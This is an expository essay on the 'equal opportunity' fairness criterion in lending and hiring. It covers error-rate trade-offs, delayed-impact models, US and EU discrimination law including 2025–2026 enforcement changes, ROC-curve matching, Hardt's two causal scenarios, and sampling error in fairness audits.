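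If the asymmetry matters for differences between groups, it may imply that their false negative rates should be unequal. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, argues that a wrongful refusal does more harm to a poor applicant than to a rich one, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person. He proposes that lenders equalize the expected harm of wrongful refusals instead of their rate. If a refused repayer loses 2 units in group 2 and 1 unit in group 1, equal rates of 20% mean an average loss of 0.4 units per repayer in group 2 and 0.2 in group 1. Rates of 10% in group 2 and 20% in group 1 would equalize the loss.

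Ramnarayan's method sorts people by income and gives mistakes about poorer people more weight. It requires an estimate of how much harm a refusal does at each income. This is feasible for loans, because economists have studied how extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. The estimate becomes harder if the harm depends on many characteristics, because the number of records the lender needs grows roughly exponentially with their number.

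His criterion is also a parity rule, so it can be met even when harm is high. Rates of 10% and 20% satisfy it, as do rates of 40% and 80%. A lender that adopts it still needs a separate reason to keep refusals low.

### Petersen and Novick's question about likely failures

Anyone who makes the asymmetry argument also has to explain why equal opportunity ignores the negatives completely instead of giving them less weight. In their 1976 article on the testing criteria, Petersen and Novick asked whether fairness also requires equal chances of rejection for applicants who would fail, if it requires equal chances of admission for applicants who would succeed. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Petersen and Novick were the first to consider equal true negative rates.

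A policy can meet one of the two requirements and violate the other, even though they sound alike. When the hypothetical lender lowers group 2's cutoff, repayers in both groups have a 90% chance of approval, but defaulters have a 70% chance of refusal in group 1 and a 55% chance in group 2. Randomizing between group 2's two cutoffs would raise that 55% to 70%, but it would lower the chance of approval for group 2's repayers to 78%.

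A defender of equal opportunity can answer that the two standards are not equally important, because an applicant who would repay has a claim to a loan, while an applicant who would default has no claim to a refusal. Refusing a group 1 applicant who would default is the right decision, and approving a similar applicant in group 2 takes nothing from the person refused.

This answer works for many cases but does not cover favours. Suppose a police officer stops 100 white drivers and 100 Black drivers, all speeding, and lets 60 white drivers and 20 Black drivers off with a warning. No driver had a claim to a warning. If Y=1 marks drivers who were not speeding, all 200 are negatives, so neither group has a false negative rate and equal opportunity cannot be used to detect a problem. The Black drivers still have a serious complaint, because the officer was more lenient to white drivers who had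 done the same thing.

The example suggests that people without a claim to the benefit can still have a claim not to be treated worse because of their race. Their complaint may have less weight than an innocent person's, but it still has some. A lender could produce a similar pattern if a loan officer overlooked warning signs for only one group. An audit limited to repayers would miss this. Comparing false positive rates would reveal a difference, but not whether the officer's leniency or the score caused it.

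Petersen and Novick argued that a college should assign a value to each possible outcome, including a high value for equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage, and choose the policy with the highest expected total, rather than add a second parity requirement. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Petersen and Novick thought parity between groups was not viable in practice and could authorize the discrimination it was meant to correct. Under their proposal, the college can count a wrongful rejection as much worse than a wrongful admission while still giving weight to both. It must also state openly how much worse, which equal opportunity does not require.

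### Loans that harm the borrower

The claim that a defaulter gains from an approval is often false. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of what happens to borrowers after the decision. Hardt is one of its authors. A bank chooses a cutoff for each group, people who repay see their credit scores rise, and people who default see theirs fall. Someone with a probability ρ of repaying can expect their score to change by:

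Δ = c₊ × ρ − c₋ × (1 − ρ)

Here c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the loss from defaulting. The model adds up these changes for everyone who gets a loan and counts a refusal as no change. Improvement means the group's average score rises, stagnation means it stays the same, and decline means it falls.

The hypothetical lender's figures for group 2 can produce all of these results. Suppose repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score. The table shows the change in the average score across all 1,000 applicants in group 2, for several assumed penalties.

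| Points lost by a borrower who defaults | Original cutoff (350 repay, 100 default) | Lower cutoff (450 repay, 225 default) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +21.25 | +22.5 |
| 150 | +11.25 | 0 |
| 200 | +6.25 | −11.25 |

The lower cutoff satisfies equal opportunity in every row. If a default lowers a borrower's score by 50 points, the extra loans slightly help group 2. At 150 points, they cancel all the improvement the group would otherwise have had. At 200 points, the group ends up worse off than if nobody in it had borrowed.

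Liu and colleagues prove the general result that equal approval rates and equal true positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. A bank that only maximizes profit never causes decline, provided that any loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. Their experiments on the 2003 credit-score data matched the theory.

This is a strong objection to treating the negatives as irrelevant, but it does not show that equalizing false positive rates would protect them. At a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, 60 people in group 1 and 150 in group 2 would get loans and default. The numbers differ because group 2 has more people who would default. As with wrongful refusals, equal rates are a poor measure of how much harm is done.

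Liu and colleagues' model also supports some replies on behalf of equal opportunity:

- In some settings, equal approval rates cause decline and equal true positive rates do not. Equal opportunity is therefore the safer choice of the two in those settings.
- If the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, fairness criteria cause decline in fewer situations, because some of the extra borrowers are better risks than their scores suggest.
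- The model gives a refusal no effect on the person refused. A wrongful refusal still does harm in it, because a group with a higher false negative rate misses out on gains and falls further behind. If refusals also reduced people's future chances, the case for lending would be stronger.

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) offers more favourable evidence from simulations of lending decisions over many rounds, using repayment data by race. Equal opportunity improved both groups in the long run. Demographic parity also ended well, after a period in which it harmed the advantaged group. According to the study, the best policy depends on the task and the starting conditions, so it does not refute Liu and colleagues' result for a single round. Liu and colleagues add that over long periods other economic changes may matter more than lending decisions.

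A better way to protect borrowers may be to account for the harm of default directly when deciding whom to lend to. Liu and colleagues describe a policy that maximizes the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. It makes more loans to the group than a profit-maximizing bank would, but none to people whose scores would be expected to fall. If repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, the policy never lends to anyone with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. It needs a reliable estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which most lenders do not have.

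### Holding the gap within a tolerance

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* proposes a compromise between low rates and equal rates. The designer minimizes wrongful refusals, weighted by group size and by how harmful they are, while keeping the false negative rates of any two groups within a tolerance τ:

|FNR of one group − FNR of another| ≤ τ

The paper suggests a tolerance of 5% as an example. If that means 5 percentage points, both the 5% and 8% rule and the 20% and 20% rule are allowed, and a designer who minimizes wrongful refusals would pick the first. The designer's goal comes from the asymmetry argument, and the parity argument limits how the designer may pursue it. The tolerance also makes the criterion easier to meet when there are many groups. Combining religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation can create more than a thousand groups,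 and exact equality across all of them may be impossible or have serious drawbacks. Cruz and Hardt allow a similar tolerance for equalized odds.

However, the formula contains no term for false positives, so the best solution would be to approve everybody, which gives every group a false negative rate of zero. The standard setup that the paper starts from includes a penalty for false positives. Restoring that penalty or limiting the number of loans would fix the problem.

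The paper raises another objection to its own idea. A designer usually knows in advance which group has the higher false negative rate. If a bank knows that it wrongly refuses African American applicants more often than white ones, a 5-point tolerance lets it keep their rate 5 points higher. If the bank instead uses the tolerance to give African American applicants a lower rate than everyone else, it is practising race-based affirmative action, which is legally contentious.

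A 5-point gap between two groups' false negative rates matters less when both rates are high. Rates of 30% and 35% are nearly the same for the people concerned, but with rates of 1% and 6%, repayers in one group are six times as likely to be refused. A designer could limit the ratio of the rates as well as the gap, although ratios become unstable when a rate is close to zero.

### What American courts compare

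Whether any of these rules is lawful depends on what the law counts as discrimination, and American courts rarely compare error rates. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers violate Title VII if they intentionally treat someone worse on one of these grounds (disparate treatment). They may also violate it unintentionally, through a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another (disparate impact).

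The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black candidates, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held that the requirements were unlawful.

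Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. A case that reaches trial now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step usually involves comparing selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. These rates cover all applicants, qualified or not.

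Hardt and colleagues discuss a formula based on this rule, which they distinguish from demographic parity because it compares rates as a ratio and sets a limit in one direction only. If an employer hired at the hypothetical lender's approval rates, the rule and equal opportunity would often disagree:

| Policy | Selected, group 1 | Selected, group 2 | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Equal opportunity |
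|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoffs | 78% | 45% | 58% | Fails | Fails |
| Lower cutoff for group 2 | 78% | 67.5% | 87% | Passes | Passes |
| Stricter cutoff for group 1 | 59% | 45% | 76% | Fails | Passes |
| Perfect prediction | 80% | 50% | 63% | Fails | Passes |

An employer that predicted performance perfectly would fail the four-fifths rule, although it rejected no qualified applicant. It would probably win at the second step, because a perfect predictor is clearly related to the job. The outcome label therefore matters legally as part of the employer's defence. The three steps together come closer to equal opportunity than the four-fifths rule does, but none requires a court to compare rejection rates among qualified people.

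*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why a court might look beyond the final selection rates. Connecticut required employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that the final result was not discriminatory. The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other Black candidates did not give those who failed the test another chance.

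This fits the idea that a capable person has a claim of their own, which good results for others in the group cannot satisfy. But the Court compared pass rates among everyone who took the test, without asking how many capable supervisors in each group had failed.

### Intent and but-for causation

A gap in error rates would prove even less in a constitutional case. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After controlling for many other factors, the researchers found that defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as defendants whose victims were Black. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld the sentence by five votes to four, because McCleskey had not proved that the decision-makers in his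 own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) gives the clearest account of what "because of" means in Title VII. The Court used but-for causation, asking whether the outcome would have been different if the employee's sex had been different and everything else had stayed the same. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has fired him because of his sex.

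The *Bostock* test resembles Castro's counterfactual test for the law school, but the two can give opposite answers. Castro imagines that the applicant had lived as a member of another group, so her grades and test scores change too. The *Bostock* test changes only her race or sex at the moment of decision and keeps her record the same. A law school that looks only at grades and scores would pass the *Bostock* test, because it would treat the same record the same way.

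Separate cutoffs for each group are hard to defend under but-for causation. If a lender approves group 2 applicants above 55% and group 1 applicants above 70%, a group 1 applicant with a score of 60% would have got the loan as a member of group 2. Separate cutoffs are therefore both the simplest way to meet equal opportunity and the easiest to challenge as disparate treatment. A lender has a stronger legal position if it improves its data or its model for everyone.

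In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court restricted what employers can do after they see unequal results. New Haven had discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that the city had discriminated by race, since it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An employer that threw out exam scores because the false negative rates were unequal would face the same difficulty, but it has more freedom when it designs the next exam.

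### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The change in federal policy began with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which President Trump signed in April 2025. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the White House argued that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution by pushing institutions to rebalance outcomes by race. The order uses "equality of opportunity" in the formal sense of one standard for everyone, whereas Hardt and colleagues' criterion often requires different cutoffs for different groups.

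According to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account by the advocacy group Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The group says the executive order also pushed them to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift orders already won on this theory. The agencies include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces fair lending rules.

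Several changes followed:

- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money, as the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) reports. These include state agencies, schools and contractors.
- On June 30, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
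- In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory because of their effects alone, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes. The Labor Department made a similar change to its rules for grants, according to HR Dive.
- In October 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported. A reliable worker whom an employer rejects because of an old arrest is a false negative, so this guidance had directly concerned the error that equal opportunity measures.

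The legal reasoning appears in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the EEOC on June 9. The office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. It argued that employers who fear such claims will make decisions based on race to avoid them. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, an approach it borrowed from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision on voting rights.

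The opinion changes each step of the test. Workers must show that the specific practice, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity. Employers need only show that the practice is a rational way to pursue a valid business purpose. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related. Workers who propose an alternative must prove that it would cause less disparity and be equally effective, taking cost into account.

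The second change matters most for false negatives. A weak test can have some connection to performance and still reject most of the people in one group who would succeed, as in Cole's Case D. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employer could defend such a test as long as it was not arbitrary. Cole thought the institution should bear the burden of a poor test, but on this reading most of the burden falls on the applicants the test wrongly rejects.

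The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that relied on it and stopped checking its tests could still lose a private lawsuit.

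The EEOC also plans to rescind its own version of the decades-old Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but no final rule appears to have been issued by early December 2026. The OPM, which manages federal personnel, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC says its withdrawal would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines, so the four-fifths rule could remain in use elsewhere. Workers could also still use unequal selection rates as evidence in court.

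### European law and existing bias

European Union law also distinguishes intentional from unintentional discrimination, which it calls direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case.

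Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2021 that equal opportunity and equalized odds fit this law poorly. They call such criteria bias-preserving, because a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes exactly will always satisfy them. If past discrimination produced those outcomes, the model can satisfy the criteria and still perpetuate the discrimination. They call criteria such as demographic parity bias-transforming, because these do not assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. They recommend that organizations compare groups' selection rates after accounting for legitimate differences between people.

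If the hypothetical lender predicted perfectly, it would still approve 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. These approval rates would satisfy equal opportunity even if group 2 repays less often because employers have long discriminated against its members.

The bias-preservation argument is strongest where the label is somebody's judgment. In hiring, the label may be a manager's rating, and a prejudiced manager can rate good workers as poor ones. The model then treats those workers as negatives, and equal opportunity no longer protects them. The argument is weaker for loan repayment, which is an event that happened, even if injustice helped to cause it. Lending to a likely defaulter would not undo the injustice, and Liu and colleagues show that the loan could leave the person worse off.

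European lenders and employers would also have trouble justifying separate cutoffs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically favoured women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider a man's individual circumstances. Separate cutoffs go further than either rule because they can favour people with lower scores.

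The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. In some circumstances they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, which makes it easier to compare false negative rates between groups. The Act does not set a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring, credit and similar uses until as late as December 2027.

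## When equal true positive rates also mean equal false positive rates

Equal opportunity allows the false positive rates to differ. But cutoffs that equalize the true positive rates sometimes equalize the false positive rates too, and the lender then meets equalized odds.

### The false positive rate that the other rates imply

Chouldechova's formula for the false positive rate comes from counting people. Take a hypothetical group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, a true positive rate of 80% and a PPV (the share of approved people who are positives) of 80%:

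1. The group has 500 positives, and the lender approves 80% of them, or 400.
2. Those 400 make up 80% of everyone the lender approves, so it approves 500 people, including 100 negatives.
3. The group has 500 negatives, so the false positive rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%.

The same steps work for any group. Out of N people, N × p are positives, where p is the base rate, and the lender approves N × p × TPR of them. For each positive it approves, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV negatives. Dividing by the number of negatives, N × (1 − p), gives the formula, with TPR in place of 1 − FNR:

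FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Another group of 1,000 has the same true positive rate and PPV but a base rate of 20%. The lender approves 160 of its 200 positives and 40 of its 800 negatives, so the false positive rate is 5%. The groups' false positive rates again differ by a factor of four, the ratio between their base-rate odds.

When true positive rates are equal, false positive rates are also equal only if the product of the base rate's odds and (1 − PPV)/PPV is the same in both groups. This happens if the groups have the same base rate and the same PPV, or if the lender approves no negatives. If the base rates differ and the lender approves some negatives, the PPVs must differ by exactly enough to offset the difference in base rates. In the example, the PPV would have to be 50% in the group with the lower base rate.

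The direction of the gap depends on what else the lender holds equal. In every row of this table, the lender approves 80% of the positives in both groups and makes the same decisions about the group with a 50% base rate.

| What else is equal across groups | False positive rate, base rate 50% | False positive rate, base rate 20% | PPV, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (80%) | 20% | 5% | 80% |
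| Approval rate (50%) | 20% | 42.5% | 32% |
| Share of refused people who are negatives (80%) | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate (20%) | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Equal opportunity holds in every row, so an auditor cannot use it to tell which group's negatives get approved more often. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that equal opportunity is also compatible with an equal share of negatives among refused people, but warns that false positive rates may then differ greatly between groups. In the third row, the lender approves 80% of both positives and negatives in the group with the lower base rate, which is no better than a lottery.

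Equal opportunity is incompatible with having both equal PPVs and equal approval rates when base rates differ. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, start from the fact that PPV times the approval rate equals the true positive rate times the base rate, since both are the share of the group who are approved positives. If both groups have the same PPV and approval rate, their true positive rates must be inversely proportional to their base rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, positives in the first group would be 40% as likely to be approved as positives in the second.

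The COMPAS data illustrate this constraint. In the records Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She found that, at any cutoff of 4 or above, about the same share of defendants rated higher-risk reoffended in both groups. The error rates therefore had to differ at each of those cutoffs, which fits ProPublica's finding that the gap remained when it counted only the highest scores as higher-risk.

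### ROC curves that coincide

The formula describes one cutoff per group, while an ROC curve covers every cutoff. Two groups with very different base rates can have the same ROC curve if people with the same label have the same distribution of scores in both groups, because each rate on the curve is calculated within a single label class.

Under equal opportunity, the lender operates at the same height on both groups' ROC curves, so the gap in false positive rates is the horizontal distance between the curves at that height. For the hypothetical lender, this gap is 15 percentage points at a true positive rate of 90% (30% versus 45%) and 5 points at 70% (15% versus 20%).

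If the two groups have the same ROC curve, which Hardt and colleagues call matching, and the curve is strictly increasing, then equal true positive rates imply equal false positive rates. Let R(f) be the true positive rate at a false positive rate of f, and let f₁ and f₂ be the two groups' false positive rates. Equal opportunity means R(f₁) = R(f₂). A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice, so f₁ = f₂, and a lender that satisfies equal opportunity also satisfies equalized odds.

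The exception is a flat stretch of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate changes but the true positive rate does not. Suppose one range of scores contains 5% of each group's defaulters and no repayers. Cutoffs at the top and bottom of the range give the same true positive rate, but their false positive rates differ by 5 percentage points. A lender that uses the top cutoff for one group and the bottom cutoff for the other meets equal opportunity but fails equalized odds. A lender that loses money on defaults has no reason to do this, since it does better using the higher cutoff for both groups.

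If two groups' ROC curves cross without coinciding, equal true positive rates mean equal false positive rates only at the crossing points. Comparing the area under each curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, can miss this difference. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes that groups with identical AUCs can have very different curves. For example, suppose one curve runs in straight lines through a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 50%, and another through 50% and 90%. Both have an AUC of 0.7.

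| True positive rate in both groups | False positive rate, curve through (10%, 50%) | False positive rate, curve through (50%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 28% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |

Moving the target from 50% to 90% reverses which group has the higher false positive rate. An auditor who wants to know whether equal opportunity will also produce equalized odds needs to see the curves themselves, at least near the cutoffs the lender might use.

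Groups can have matching ROC curves under label shift, when their base rates differ but people with the same label have the same distribution of features in each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a score that ignores group then satisfies equalized odds.

### Hardt's two scenarios

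Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary populations whose scores have matching curves. Each population has two groups of equal size. In group 1, 88% of people would repay a loan, compared with 12% in group 2.

In Scenario I, the financial-record scenario, group affects the chance of repaying, and whether someone is a repayer affects their financial record. Repayers' records average 1 and defaulters' average −1, each with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. Repayers' records follow the same distribution in both groups. The lender also knows something that reveals each applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home.

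The lender predicts repayment best with a score equal to the record plus 1 for applicants in group 1 and the record minus 1 for applicants in group 2. The adjustment reflects the difference in base rates. In either group, a score of 0 means a 50% chance of repaying, a score of 1 means 88%, and a score of −1 means 12%. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the lender does best to approve everyone who scores above 0.

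| | Average score | Approved with one cutoff of 0 | Group cutoff | Approved with group cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 repayers | 2 | 98% | 1 | 84% |
| Group 1 defaulters | 0 | 50% | 1 | 16% |
| Group 2 repayers | 0 | 50% | −1 | 84% |
| Group 2 defaulters | −2 | 2% | −1 | 16% |

With one cutoff, the true positive rates are 98% and 50% and the false positive rates are 50% and 2%, so the score fails both criteria badly.

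To equalize the true positive rates, the lender must set each group's cutoff the same distance from its repayers' average, which puts group 1's cutoff 2 higher than group 2's. The defaulters' averages are also 2 apart, so the same cutoffs equalize the false positive rates. This works for any target true positive rate, because the curves match and have no flat stretches. For example, cutoffs of 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2 give both groups a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%.

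The paper's formula for these cutoffs appears to have a sign error. It gives the group cutoff as t − A, where t is the cutoff on the record and A is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2. Since the score is the record plus A, the cutoff should be t + A. With t = 0, the printed formula would set cutoffs of −1 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, moving the true positive rates further apart, to 99.9% and 16%.

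Equalizing the rates doubles the lender's mistakes, from 8% of applicants in each group to 16%. It also widens the gap between the groups' PPVs. With one cutoff, 94% of approved applicants in group 1 and 75% in group 2 would repay. With separate group cutoffs, the figures are 98% and 42%, which is the compensating difference that Chouldechova's formula requires.

In the wealth scenario, which Hardt and colleagues call Scenario II, group affects wealth, and wealth affects repayment. Two people with the same wealth have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group, so the best score is wealth alone. In group 1, wealth is spread around an average of 2 for 88% of people and around 0 for the other 12%. In group 2, it is spread around 0 for 12% of people and around −2 for the other 88%. A person with wealth of 0 has a 50% chance of repaying, and a person with wealth of 1 has an 88% chance.

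### Different causes, identical statistics

The two scenarios produce the same data on groups, scores and labels. Those data depend only on the group sizes, the spread of scores within each group, and the chance of repaying at each score. The group sizes are equal in both scenarios. The scores have the same two humps, because the humps in the financial-record scenario are the repayers and defaulters. The chance of repaying at each score is also the same, and it doesn't depend on group in either scenario once the score is known. Every figure in the table above therefore applies to the wealth scenario too.

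So no test that uses only groups, scores and labels can distinguish the two scenarios. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious. Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are all oblivious. If the best score fails an oblivious test in one scenario, it also fails that test in the other.

The causes, however, suggest different moral judgments. In the financial-record scenario, the lender's best score adds a bonus for belonging to group 1, so two applicants with the same record can get different decisions. This looks like profiling. The cutoffs of 1 and −1 cancel the bonus, so the lender judges everyone on their record alone.

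In the wealth scenario, the best score treats applicants with the same wealth identically. But under the cutoffs of 1 and −1, a group 1 applicant needs 2 more units of wealth than a group 2 applicant to qualify. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action. They still think it is reasonable because it moves the burden of uncertainty to the lender.

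Someone who thinks separate standards are justified only when they undo profiling would accept the group cutoffs in one scenario and reject them in the other. They would need to know how the score was produced, which they cannot learn from the error rates.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose an auditor also has everyone's financial record and wealth. In a population that fits both scenarios, wealth equals the record plus 1 in group 1 and the record minus 1 in group 2, so the auditor can calculate either from the other and the person's group. The data would still fit both causal stories. The auditor needs to know what the features mean, for example whether a feature records a cause of a person's ability to repay or an effect of their reliability.

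The bell curves make the example easy to calculate, but part of the problem doesn't depend on them. If a score is calibrated, group adds no information about the label once the score is known. The same data could then have come from a process where group affects the score and only the score affects the label, as in the wealth scenario. An auditor who sees a calibrated score with unequal error rates can never rule out that kind of explanation from the data alone. The exact match is more fragile, because real wealth is unlikely to have two humps of exactly the required sizes. A lender that relied on wealth would usually see at least slightly different curves.

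Hardt and colleagues conclude that meeting or violating their criteria does not prove whether a decision rule is fair. They recommend using the criteria to find possible problems to investigate further.

### How many positives an audit needs

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows the true rates. Hardt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and set sampling error aside, arguing that samples give very accurate estimates when groups and labels are reasonably balanced. But real audits often have few positives in the smaller group.

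The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a true positive rate r estimated from n positives, it is:

standard error = √(r × (1 − r)/n)

| Positives in the group | Standard error at a true positive rate of 80% | Range that would contain about 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76% to 84% |

The measured gap between two groups' true positive rates includes sampling error from both groups. If each group has 50 positives and an actual true positive rate of 80%, the measured gap will often be 10 points or more, and it will exceed 16 points about 5% of the time. With 500 positives in each group, it will exceed 5 points about 5% of the time. An auditor needs about 1,100 positives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 75%. If the base rate is 20%, that takes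 about 5,500 people in each group.

The true and false positive rates are also estimated from different numbers of people. A group of 250 people with a base rate of 20% has 50 positives and 200 negatives. Its false positive rate is estimated from four times as many people as its true positive rate, so the false positive rate has half the standard error if both rates are equally far from 50%. An audit of such a group could easily detect a gap in false positive rates and miss an equally large gap in true positive rates. It would then look as if only equalized odds failed, when equal opportunity failed too.

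Sampling error also affects a lender whose groups have matching ROC curves. If the lender sets a cutoff from 50 positives, aiming for the 84% true positive rate in Hardt and colleagues' example, it will typically miss that target by about 5 points on new applicants. The curve rises at 45 degrees there, so the false positive rate will be off by about the same amount in the same direction. Matching curves guarantee that equal true positive rates bring equal false positive rates, but they don't guarantee that the lender's true positive rates are equal.

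In *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Lewis (1979) simulated selection tests under conditions based on the agency's air traffic control training. Each of the 100 simulated samples had 1,000 people, with 100 of them randomly assigned to the "minority", so the test was equally fair to both groups by construction. Yet across samples, the majority's true positive rate ranged from 0.86 to 1.20 times the minority's.

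A large dataset can still contain few positives for some groups. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited models that predict which hospital patients with diabetes will be readmitted within 30 days. The test data covered 19,938 hospital stays, but the true positive rates for two racial groups were estimated from only 43 and 31 positives. If both groups' true positive rates were 80%, the standard errors of the estimates would be about 6 and 7 percentage points.

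Auditors often ignore this and apply a fixed limit, such as a maximum gap of 5 points. Zhang and Chu show that a small change can move a model across such a limit. They used a language model to classify people's employment status from census records and measured the equalized odds gap between men and women. At full numerical precision, the gap was 5.15 points and the model failed the audit. In a compressed format that companies use to save computing power, the gap was 3.94 points and the model passed. They do not conclude that the compressed version is fairer, because in every case where compression changed the verdict, the limit was within the range of sampling error.

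Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that a fixed limit is the same for a group of 10 as for a group of 10,000. They propose testing whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, with a separate method for groups too small for the usual approximations. In their example on approval rates, if a model refuses 30% of people overall, at least 6 refusals in a group of 10 are needed to show that it disadvantages the group. If it refuses 90%, even refusing every member of a group smaller than 35 is not enough to show this. The approach extends to other criteria, but for equal opportunity the relevant size is the number of positives in the group.

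A statistical test creates the opposite risk, because auditors may treat a gap that is not statistically significant as no gap. In simulations reported by *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method for finding disparities in small subgroups detected a real gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling such cases unresolved. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) similarly argues that an audit should specify when uncertain evidence calls for correction, monitoring, more data or no action.

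The problem grows as auditors divide people into smaller groups, because each rate is then calculated from fewer people. Checking these groups is still worthwhile, since Chouldechova warns that equal error rates overall do not guarantee equal rates within them. Among defendants charged only with misdemeanours, Black non-reoffenders were more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk rating from COMPAS, even when they had similar numbers of prior offences.

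Labelling more records would make estimates of true positive rates more precise, but in medicine, doctors may have labelled only a small share of the records. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer labels. It uses the labelled records to estimate the missing labels, then calculates the true positive rates from the much larger unlabelled set. In two audits, of health records and medical images, the method cut the variance of the estimates by about half. Doubling the number of labelled records would have roughly the same effect, reducing a standard error of 5.7 points to about 4.

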